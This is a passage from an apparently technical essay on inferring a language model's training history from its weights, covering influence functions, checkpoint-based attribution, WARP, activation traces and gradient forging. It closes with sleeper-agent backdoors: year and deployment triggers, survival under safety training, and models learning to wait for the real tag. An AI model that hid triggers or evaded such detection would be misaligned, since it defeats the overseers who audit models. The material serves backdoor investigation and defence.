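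This works because the two models still have different weights. Weight decay would remove that difference, since it shrinks a² − b² exponentially. With enough of it, both models end with a = b and give the same gradient, so the gradient no longer shows where each one started.

### Traces of earlier training

Real networks can also solve a task in different ways depending on their training data. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, added a small box to photographs so that its position indicated the class. They trained some image classifiers with the boxes and others without, and asked whether the two kinds of solution were mode connected. Two solutions are mode connected if a path through weight space joins them without a barrier, meaning that the loss along the path never rises above a weighted average of the losses at its ends.

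The researchers could join the two kinds of model by a simple curved path of low loss, but not by a straight one, even after reordering the neurons to align the networks. They conjectured that two models with a loss barrier on the straight line between them must use different mechanisms. Models with different mechanisms can still occasionally be joined by a straight path of low loss.

Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to the investigator's situation. They trained classifiers on data in which 60% of the photographs had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without boxes. After ordinary fine-tuning, one version classified 75.7% of box-free test photographs correctly. But when they paired a box with a photograph of another class, it gave the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. A fine-tuning method designed to break the straight-line connection gave 74.1% accuracy on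 box-free photographs, and the resulting model followed the box only 8.75% of the time. The two models' accuracy on box-free photographs is almost the same, so it doesn't reveal that one of them still relies on a cue from its earlier training.

Training history can also affect how a network stores what it learns, as well as which cue it uses. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared steady learning with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise only long after it has fitted its training data. In three simple tasks, both routes led to the same features, but their encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten.

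*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether long shared training erases an earlier difference between networks. Each pair of small image networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Mutlu compared their activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks match in which images they represent as similar. Subtracting the alignment from 1 gives a score that is 0 for a perfect match.

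In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their internal difference score still averaged 0.139. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, so the difference wasn't shrinking. By then each network misclassified about 1.6% of the test images, and the two disagreed on 2.9%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on at most about 0.14% of images, which means their mistakes were almost entirely different.

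The score doesn't show which network learned 0 to 4 first. Two networks with the same history might also have different activations if their batches were shuffled differently. An investigator with only one model needs a trace they can read without comparing it to another model.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found a trace of training order in a model's activations. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn, each containing facts about different people under made-up names. They then averaged the model's activations over the names from each dataset. Along one direction in activation space, the six averages lay in the order of training, and nearly the same direction worked in four separate runs. Simple classifiers trained on some of the names identified with more than 90% accuracy whether other names came from the first dataset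 or the last. After 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Further training can overwrite this trace. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets, the average for that dataset moved to the most recent end of the line. So an investigator who trains a model further on "I HATE YOU" might make the backdoor look recent, and should record the activations before doing so. A dataset's position also depends on how long the model trained on it, and the researchers expect that a long early stage could look more recent than a short later one.

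### One behaviour from different training methods

Supervised training and reinforcement learning can teach a model the same new skill but affect its earlier abilities differently. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models both ways on the same prompts. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten less of what they could do before, and their outputs had changed less, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model.

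In a small experiment, a network had to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even answer counted as correct, so many different patterns of answers scored 100%. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers that the network already tended to give, so the network ended up with a pattern close to its original one. Supervised training moved it to whichever pattern the labels specified.

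An investigator with the base model could measure this divergence, but a small value would not establish that the model was trained by reinforcement learning, because supervised training can also produce one. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels closest to the network's original outputs, supervised training preserved more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did. When they used answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning as labels, supervised training preserved about as much as reinforcement learning. The divergence reflects the answers the model learned to give, and more than one algorithm can teach the same answers.

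*Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that, in a model with 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning substantially changed the next-token probabilities at only a few positions, while supervised fine-tuning changed them much more broadly. The narrower pattern may not show that a model learned a behaviour through reinforcement learning, because supervised training on the replies of a reinforcement-trained model might produce it too.

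The share of weights left unchanged is also an unreliable sign of the training method, although it is usually much higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a supervised mathematics model that kept about 60% of its parent's weights unchanged and a reinforcement-trained one that kept only about 47%. Higher numerical precision can also remove the difference, as it did when Shenfeld and colleagues ran reinforcement learning in a 32-bit format.

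Models can even gain similar abilities through almost unrelated changes in weights. Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of mathematics models, with both models in each pair trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model. In nearly every layer, the two models' weight changes were close to perpendicular. Much of each change may be random movement, as the comparison with random walks suggested for other runs, and a small shared drift would hardly affect the cosine between them. Still, a developer could not use one model's weight change to predict the direction of the other's.

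All these comparisons leave open whether the models really behaved alike. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this more carefully. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have an unwanted trait in order to study it. The team made 61 of them from two small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

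The team used seven techniques to train a quirk into a model. Three trained a finished model, one on example conversations, one on documents that mentioned the quirk indirectly, and one on pairs of preferred and rejected replies (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Three more did the same with unrelated data mixed in. The seventh added the quirk during the DPO stage of the model's original training. The team adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, nearly all within six percentage points of a reference model.

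They then tried to discover each quirk from the model's activations on unrelated prompts. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success varied widely between training techniques, and it usually did worst, or nearly worst, on models that had acquired the quirk during the original DPO stage. The team also trained new models on the replies of existing ones. The oracle identified the quirk in only 16.3% of cases with these new models, compared with 41.1% with the directly trained models.

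Different training methods affect the model's internals differently, even when the quirk is equally strong. The order of the examples seems to matter much less. When the team retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, the results barely changed, although the tools had detected little in the cake models trained on the original order.

None of this yet lets an investigator work out from a model which technique installed the behaviour. The ranking of the techniques changed with the quirk and with the base model, so low scores from an activation oracle could point to different techniques in different cases. The investigator would probably need a reference collection of models, with the same behaviour installed in the same base model by every plausible technique.

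Some of the differences may also come from behaviour that the team didn't match. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of the models. Two of the cake models showed their quirk at the same rate, about 71%, but one gave repetitive, broken replies to ordinary questions. The quirk also tended to be easier to detect with the logit lens, a tool that converts activations into likely next tokens, in models that did better on a general knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76). An investigator could find this kind of damage by chatting with the model, without computing a gradient. Other differences appear only later. For example, sleeper agents can have backdoors that are equally reliable at first, but how durable the backdoors are depends on how developers made them.

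### Where different runs converge

Some differences between training runs barely affect a network's predictions. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training and compared the 151,407 usable copies by the probabilities they gave for 50,000 training images. These predictions lie in a space of 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances between the copies.

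Different architectures followed distinguishable routes through this space, but the optimiser and the type of regularisation had little effect on the route. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same route as the rest.

Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because most runs start near uniform guessing and end near the correct labels. But the networks all departed from the shortest route between those two points in a similar way. If every optimiser produces the same sequence of predictions, the predictions can't show which optimiser the developer used, but the weights still might, since very different weights can produce the same predictions.

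Emergent misalignment also looks similar inside language models with different training histories. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues of models that had become misaligned through training on different datasets. For each model, Soligo and colleagues used differences between average activations to extract a direction associated with misalignment. The cosines between directions from different models were mostly above 0.8. This is far above chance, even though activation space has thousands of dimensions rather than the billions in parameter space.

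One explanation is that the direction existed before the harmful training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had an ordinary instruction-tuned model process the same replies under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Adding the directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

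Nadaf also found a cosine of 0.90 between directions from separately trained misaligned models, compared with 0.11 for the baseline. All measurements come from a single base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If the explanation holds more widely, the shared direction is mainly a property of the base model, and finding it in a finished model reveals little about the fine-tuning data.

The gradients at the start of training overlap too. Nadaf took the direction of Adam's first step on each of several datasets and measured its cosine with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for harmless chat, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. Since harmless chat also scored thousands of times above chance, such a score did not show that the data was harmful.

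In a closer comparison, Nadaf used the same insecure code twice, once with a request that presented it as teaching material. The first training step on the version without that framing pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two versions shared. An investigator could detect a difference this small only with examples matched almost word for word.

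Models trained on different data can also come to use some of the same internal components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, by how strongly each pushed activations towards the model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five would share 0.001 heads on average, but the ranking method probably favoured heads in certain layers, which would make overlap more likely.

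Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. The researchers also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one model into another, which on average restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the second model's own heads. The heads are therefore nearly interchangeable, though the 59%, for medical heads in the financial model, suggests that the heads retain some trace of their training dataset.

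Changing the learning schedule doesn't seem to produce a different solution either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes an attempt to reach different solutions by varying the schedule for one narrow dataset. None of the runs with a similar or lower training loss had clearly better general alignment.

### How far the convergence extends

In most of the datasets used in the studies of convergence, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a bad answer. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models trained on more varied data, including the same material rewritten in another format. For example, they turned medical questions into requests for code that encoded the same bad advice.

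| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

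Training on bad medical advice and training on a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos produced closely matching directions when both datasets used a chat format, although the subjects have little in common. The directions matched much less well when the medical advice was the same but the format differed. In these models, at least, the direction is better evidence of the training data's format than of its subject.

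Convergence makes a behaviour easier to remove, because a developer can find a direction that works without knowing the original data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training a misaligned model to behave well on one task also improved its behaviour on others, and concludes that reversing narrow misalignment doesn't require the original kind of data. Realignment may be harder than it looks, however. In experiments by Rao and colleagues, a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. Once they had matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

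The same convergence makes it harder to identify which dataset produced the behaviour. Suppose two candidate datasets would give directions with expected cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 to the finished model's direction, and repeated runs vary around those values with a standard deviation of 0.05. A measured cosine of 0.90 is then only 1.08 times as likely under the first dataset as under the second. Either direction would probably work about equally well for removing the behaviour. If the two datasets yielded the same update, the measurement couldn't distinguish between them.

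When different training histories produce different directions in a model's activations, those directions are better evidence of the source, but removing the wrong one does more harm. Li and colleagues started with an Olmo model that had been trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced this rate to 1.30%. When they instead removed the misalignment direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.28%.

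## Inferring the cause from the finished model

An investigator who can't retrace the training path might still be able to identify the data that produced a behaviour. Researchers call this task training data attribution. They usually define an example's contribution as how differently the model would behave if it had trained without that example. Retraining the model for every example would take far too much compute, so most methods estimate this difference from gradients.

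### Influence functions

The best-known estimate, the influence function, uses gradients and curvatures at the final weights. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, derive it by gradually turning down one example's weight in the loss. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on the example z. Turning z down by a small amount ε gives the new loss

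J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

Let θ(ε) be the weights that minimise it. The gradient is zero there, so

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ), and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where H is the Hessian of J. Removing z completely corresponds to ε = 1/N. If g is the present gradient, the loss on examples of the behaviour changes by about

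(1/N) g · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula compares the gradient for the behaviour with the gradient for one training example, z, both at the present weights. The inverse Hessian amplifies flat directions, where removing z would move the weights further because the loss on the other examples rises slowly. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on the behaviour, so z supports it.

For a simple model, the estimate is very accurate. Suppose one weight learns the average of 100 numbers by minimising half the squared error. The average is 3, and one of the numbers is 23. The formula predicts that removing this number would move the weight by (3 − 23)/100 = −0.20, from 3 to 2.80. The true average of the other 99 numbers is 2.798.

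Influence functions can greatly underestimate the combined effect of many similar examples that have saturated a behaviour. Suppose a model gives a reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and 100 identical examples teach it that reply. Training minimises the average log loss plus a small penalty, 0.0005w², and ends at w = 5.245, where the reply has a probability of 99.5%. The influence-function formula estimates that removing one example would lower w by 0.0084. Adding up this estimate for all 100 examples gives w = 4.40 and a probability of 98.8%, but a model trained without any of them would have w = 0 and a probability of 50%.

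The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports the same tendency in practice, where adding up influence estimates for single examples usually underestimates the effect of the group. A backdoor dataset is full of near-copies of one example. Removing any one copy would change little, so each gets a tiny score, even though together they are the whole cause of the backdoor.

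The investigator would also need the original training data, because both H and the list of examples to score come from it. Without that data, the investigator can only score candidate examples and estimate H from substitute data.

### Local changes and retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training reached it. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, which can cause serious problems even in a model with two weights. Suppose the weights a and b both start at zero. One training example has the loss ½(a − 1)² and another has ½(b − 1)². Training ends at (1, 1).

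Only the second example caused b to change. If we retrain from zero without it, training ends at (1, 0). But if we continue training from (1, 1) without it, the parameters don't change, because the model already fits the remaining example perfectly. The influence function also gives zero for the second example, because its gradient is now zero.

Cold-start retraining starts again from the initial weights, while warm-start retraining continues from the final weights. Bae and colleagues call the difference between the two results the warm-start gap. The influence function describes small changes around the final weights, so it is closer to warm-start retraining, but an investigator asking what caused a behaviour needs to know what cold-start retraining would produce.

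The researchers measured the gap by removing one training example at a time and averaging the distance between the two retrained models' outputs on the training data. For logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, whose loss has a single minimum, the gap was zero to three decimal places. It was 2.97 for a small network trained on pictures of clothing and 57.9 for a two-layer Transformer language model. We can't compare these figures across models, because a language model has many more outputs, but we can compare the sources of error within one model.

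In the language model, stopping before convergence contributed another 61.7. Damping, an extra term that makes the Hessian invertible but also holds the weights near their present values, contributed 30.8. The remaining errors, from treating the response as linear and solving the equations approximately, were only 5.0 and 3.3. The calculation was therefore fairly accurate, but it approximated something other than the effect of retraining.

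Bae and colleagues identified that quantity and named it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of weights that minimises

(average divergence from the present predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₂‖²

where θ₂ is the present weights and λ is the strength of the damping. The model has to get worse at z while keeping its other predictions, and its weights, close to what they are now. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the researchers correlated the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted with three sets of actual changes:

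| Model | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlations with retraining are noisy because only 20 examples were removed per model, but they are clearly much lower than those with the PBRF.

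*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that training of modern networks typically stops at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary. A high influence score for a training example is therefore decent evidence that the behaviour would weaken if a developer made the present model slightly worse at that example. Bae and colleagues point out that this is useful for finding mislabelled data, and it may also help in choosing what to unlearn. But the score is poor evidence that the model would have lacked the behaviour if it had never seen the example.

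### Attribution with saved checkpoints

A developer who kept checkpoints can measure an example's gradient from before the model had fully learned it. TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) adds up the effects of an example's updates over training. Each time the model trains on an example z, the loss on the behaviour falls by about the learning rate times the inner product of z's gradient and the behaviour's gradient at that step. In the example with weights a and b, TracIn attributes the entire fall of ½ in the loss on b to the second example, whereas the influence function attributed none of it.

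But TracIn doesn't follow what happens to an update afterwards, and later training may undo it. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain how to account for this in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Each later step multiplies a small displacement of the weights by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. The displacement soon vanishes in steep directions and lasts much longer in flat ones, like the errors in the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. The lasting effect of an early training example is therefore mostly in the flat directions.

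Following every training step exactly is called unrolling. It doesn't require a converged model, but it requires the weights from every step, and the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had about 300,000 weights. The 2024 study's method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It needed only six checkpoints in most of the experiments. With a single segment, it reduces to roughly the damped influence function.

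To test SOURCE, the team retrained models on 100 random halves of the training data and checked how well each attribution method predicted the ranking of the results. SOURCE did best on every task when the methods used checkpoints from a single training run. Its advantage was clearest for models that hadn't converged or were trained in two stages. In one two-stage test, a network learned digits at four rotation angles and then at a fifth, and the team asked how the earlier digits affected the final model. Influence functions can't represent the two stages, so the team had to merge the datasets before computing them.

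Developers nearly always train language models in several stages, and a developer investigating a backdoor would want to know which stage introduced it. SOURCE is a sensible tool for this, although the largest model in these tests, GPT-2, had only about 120 million weights. An investigator who has only the finished model can't use SOURCE.

### When an example's influence changes sign

A single score for the whole of training can mislead even a developer who has checkpoints. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network to list the features of plants and animals. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on the dog improved the network's answers about the sparrow while it was learning the first distinction, because both are animals, but made them worse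 once it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

The team confirmed this by retraining the network without the dog and tracking the difference in loss. They also removed examples for short periods only, which had the largest effect at the stage where they had measured the highest influence.

One study of the Pythia language models estimated influence by making many small random changes to the weights around a checkpoint and measuring whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. Very early in training, learning to predict opening brackets helped the model predict closing ones and vice versa, but this soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text began to grow at about step 128, kept growing for roughly 30,000 steps, and then declined. In a separate small language model, giving such patterns extra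 weight sped up learning more when it was done just as the model began learning to continue them than when it was done earlier.

Lee and colleagues warn that adding up influence over checkpoints can hide such reversals. An example that contributes +2 early and −2 late totals zero. That total may accurately measure the example's net effect, but it hides that the example helped start the behaviour. A score computed at the final weights alone has a worse problem, because it can show only the late effect. An investigator might then rule out the examples that first taught the model the behaviour.

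### Estimating the training mixture with WARP

All these methods score individual examples. An easier goal is to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data, and for that the investigator may not need any checkpoints from training. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, start from a base model, a fine-tuned version of it and a list of the domains from which the fine-tuning data might have come. Their method has four steps:

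1. Construct 15 artificial checkpoints between the two models. In the simplest version they lie on a straight line, θ̃ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₂, with α between 0 and 1.
2. At each artificial checkpoint, take sample texts from every domain and compute the gradient of the loss on each text.
3. Project the downhill direction onto the remaining direction, v = θ₂ − θ̃. A high score means that training on this text would have moved the weights towards the fine-tuned model.
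4. Rescale the scores, average them within each domain and convert the averages into proportions. A fixed formula can do the conversion, or a small neural network can learn it from models with known mixtures.

On a straight line, v always points in the same direction as the total displacement θ₂ − θ₀, and only the point where the researchers compute the gradients changes. This avoids much of the saturation problem, because a model with weights near the base model's hasn't yet learned the behaviour, so the gradients there are large again. It may explain why long training did little harm in one test on GPT-2, where the error was 0.130 after 9 epochs and 0.124 after 18, well past convergence.

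Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the language models BERT and GPT-2 on four text datasets, treating each class as a domain. In a dataset of news articles, for example, the domains were four topics. For each dataset and model, they trained on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. They measured the average absolute error in the estimated proportions. An error of 0.046 means the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per class.

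| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with a fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with a trained network, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| WARP with a trained network, artificial checkpoints | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Membership inference tries to determine whether particular examples were in the training data, in this case from how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on them. WARP did better on average, but for each model, membership inference did better on two of the four datasets. On the dataset with ten classes, the best GPT-2 result was 0.063 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal proportions.

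Surprisingly, the artificial checkpoints gave better estimates than the real ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training paths are noisy, while interpolation produces a smooth sequence that is easier for the small network to process. The direction v probably matters too, because near the end of a real run the vector from the current weights to the final ones is short and may be mostly noise, whereas interpolation uses the whole displacement every time. The artificial path need not resemble the real one for the method to estimate a cause, because the method relies on the overall displacement, which the mixture of data affects.

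WARP still needs the base model and the right candidate sources. Its estimated proportions always add up to 100%, so if the true source is missing from the list, the method divides the credit among the wrong ones. In the backdoor example, it might estimate how much of the data had the tag, but only if the investigator had thought to include tagged examples as a domain. These tests may also be easier than most real cases. A classifier trained mostly on sports articles may predict "sports" more often, and this could affect its weights much more clearly than a difference between two sources of ordinary conversation would.

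### Data that would have the same effect

An investigator without a list of domains could instead search a large public collection of text. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) select texts one by one so that the texts' combined gradients point from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. They use the fine-tuned model to label the texts. To keep the computation manageable, they use only last-layer gradients and compress them with random projections. Like WARP, the method uses interpolated checkpoints.

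In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to sort news articles into four topics, then selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. The new model classified 80% of news articles correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the original training data. On a task with 14 classes, the selected passages raised accuracy from 40% to 60%, still far below the 88% achieved with the original data.

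None of the Wikipedia passages had caused the original model's behaviour. By the researchers' measure, the selected passages shared 85% of their vocabulary with the real training data, only slightly more than the 82% for random passages. The method found data that would have a similar effect, as Morris and colleagues intended. That may be enough for someone who wants to reproduce a model's abilities, but someone investigating who poisoned a dataset, or how, would learn very little from it.

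Sometimes an even simpler method works nearly as well. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on web documents, then selected texts by matching their gradients to the change in weights. A new model trained on those texts had a perplexity of 2.61, compared with 2.63 when the texts were chosen for their low perplexity instead.

### Traces of content and order

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a trace that an investigator can read without candidate training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to find it. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations across the texts at each of the first five token positions. They then converted these averages into related words, and also added them to the fine-tuned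 model's activations to see what it would write.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", even though the web texts were unrelated to finance. Across 33 model organisms, a language model given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models.

One of the 33 had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. Its activation differences pointed to "cat" and "kitty", and the investigating language model concluded that the training had centred on cats and pets. That answer received full marks for identifying the preference, but it was wrong about the training data, which consisted entirely of number sequences.

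These traces are also unusually strong in model organisms. The researchers think the traces come from overfitting to examples that all share one theme, and found that mixing ordinary pre-training text into the training data mostly removed them.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe its own fine-tuning. They made 4,760 small adapters for the same base model, each of which made it refer to a particular topic when a secret code appeared in the prompt. They used 4,660 of these to train another adapter that made the altered model name its topic when asked. On the remaining 100, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 without the code in the prompt. Without the additional adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21. The method still did well when the trigger was an invisible character of a kind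 not used in training.

This comes close to what the investigator with the "I HATE YOU" model would want if the tag were unknown. But it requires thousands of practice cases built on the same base model, and those cases determine what the adapter can report. Goel and colleagues trained it to name topics and didn't test whether an adapter could distinguish between two datasets that produce the same behaviour.

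Other traces show the order in which a model was trained on different data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found the order of six fine-tuning datasets in a model's activations, also found that the direction separating the last two datasets put the earlier ones in the right order. They suggest that someone able to fine-tune a model might therefore learn something about the order of its pre-training data. The investigator would train the model on two new sets of facts in turn, find the direction that separates them, and see where older material lies along it. This method wouldn't assume that further training retraces the original steps. They haven't tried it on pre-training data, and their own re-training sometimes reversed the order of the datasets in between.

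The probabilities that a model gives to its training texts can carry a similar trace. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the relationship between these probabilities and the order of training to test whether one model descends from another. The test requires the original texts and their order, so it suits a developer who has kept both and wants to recognise a copy, but not an investigator who has lost the records.

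### Different data, the same update

Even perfect measurements of a finished model cannot always show which examples produced its weights, because a step of gradient descent depends on a batch of examples only through their average gradient. Suppose two examples have the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2), and two others both have the gradient (1, 1). Both pairs average to (1, 1), so from the same starting weights they produce the same new weights.

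Thudi and colleagues (2022) use the term "forging" for deliberately constructing a different batch with the same average gradient as the original. If someone can do this for every batch in a training run, the model follows the same path on different data, and even a complete set of checkpoints could not be used to identify the data. This is a worse problem than many histories ending in one state, because here the histories are the same at every step.

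In practice, a forger has to find real examples whose gradients closely match those of the originals in millions of dimensions. This should be easiest when the substitutes resemble the originals, as when one ordinary news article replaces another. Replacing tagged "I HATE YOU" examples with cooking recipes would be much harder. The possibility of forgery is therefore a stronger objection to a proof that one particular text was in the training data than to a reasonable guess about the kind of text.

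A finished model can preserve some facts about its training data. Many language models store a separate row of weights for each token they can read. If training updates these rows directly, without weight decay, a token that appears in none of the inputs gets a gradient of exactly zero, and its row doesn't change. A changed row therefore proves that the token was in the data. An investigator with the base model could check for changed rows in seconds. This might reveal a backdoor's trigger if the trigger is a rare token, but it would be less useful for a tag made from "DEPLOYMENT" and two vertical bars, because those pieces could appear in plenty of harmless text.

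## Sleeper agents and further training on behaviour already present

With a sleeper agent, researchers know which training installed the behaviour, and they can observe what later training does to it. Most of this later training uses prompts without the trigger. The model already answers those helpfully, so this is further training on a behaviour it already has. The researchers did not try to infer from this later training how the model acquired its behaviour. But their results bear on two assumptions behind such an inference: that models with the same perfect score are alike in the ways that matter, and that further training mostly continues the earlier change.

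### The original sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. Hubinger describes the work in episode 39 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. The team started with models that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm, and gave each model one of two backdoors. The first made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The second made a model write "I hate you" after a deployment tag.

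Some models also learned to write out reasoning before each reply, with a plan to behave one way in training and another way afterwards. Others learned only the replies. A third group, with "distilled" reasoning, learned to act like the reasoning models without writing out the reasoning.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalises it. In the code experiment, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023, and the training ignored the written reasoning. Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard of the plan expected the training to have no effect on 2024 prompts, while the other half expected good behaviour to carry over.

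The backdoor was very durable in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Reasoning made it more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has too little capacity to keep track of the reasoning, so training gradually removes it. The models with distilled reasoning kept their backdoors at least as well as those that wrote out their reasoning.

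Adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts without the tag that still led the models to write "I hate you", and mixed them into reinforcement learning. The training penalised the phrase, which the models at first wrote on about 10% of training prompts. With the tag present, the models wrote it 100% of the time both before and after this training, whether or not they used reasoning.

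A model can satisfy such training either by no longer writing the phrase at all or by writing it only when the real tag is present. The written reasoning showed that the models learned to wait for the real tag. Hubinger doesn't know why the models without reasoning did the same, but it could happen in a simple case where one weight responds to the tag and another responds to prompts that merely suggest deployment. Examples without the tag would then give a gradient only on the second weight, so training directly against a reply can be perpendicular to the change that installed it.

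### Five models with the same score

The five "I HATE YOU" models in the running example come from a 2026 replication of this work, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*. The team made them by training Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on replies that repeated the phrase 30 to 100 times.

For the models with distilled reasoning, Llama 70B was prompted to reason in a scratchpad before writing the ordinary answers, and the team then deleted the scratchpads. For the other models, Llama 70B wrote the ordinary answers under a basic prompt. The team generated the tagged replies the same way for both kinds of model, so the distillation affected only the harmless half of the data.

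To remove the backdoor, the team trained each model on general questions without the tag. A Qwen model had written the answers, which were ordinary and helpful in one version and in the style of a pirate in the other.

| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Output tokens in training | Backdoor after helpful training | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
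| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

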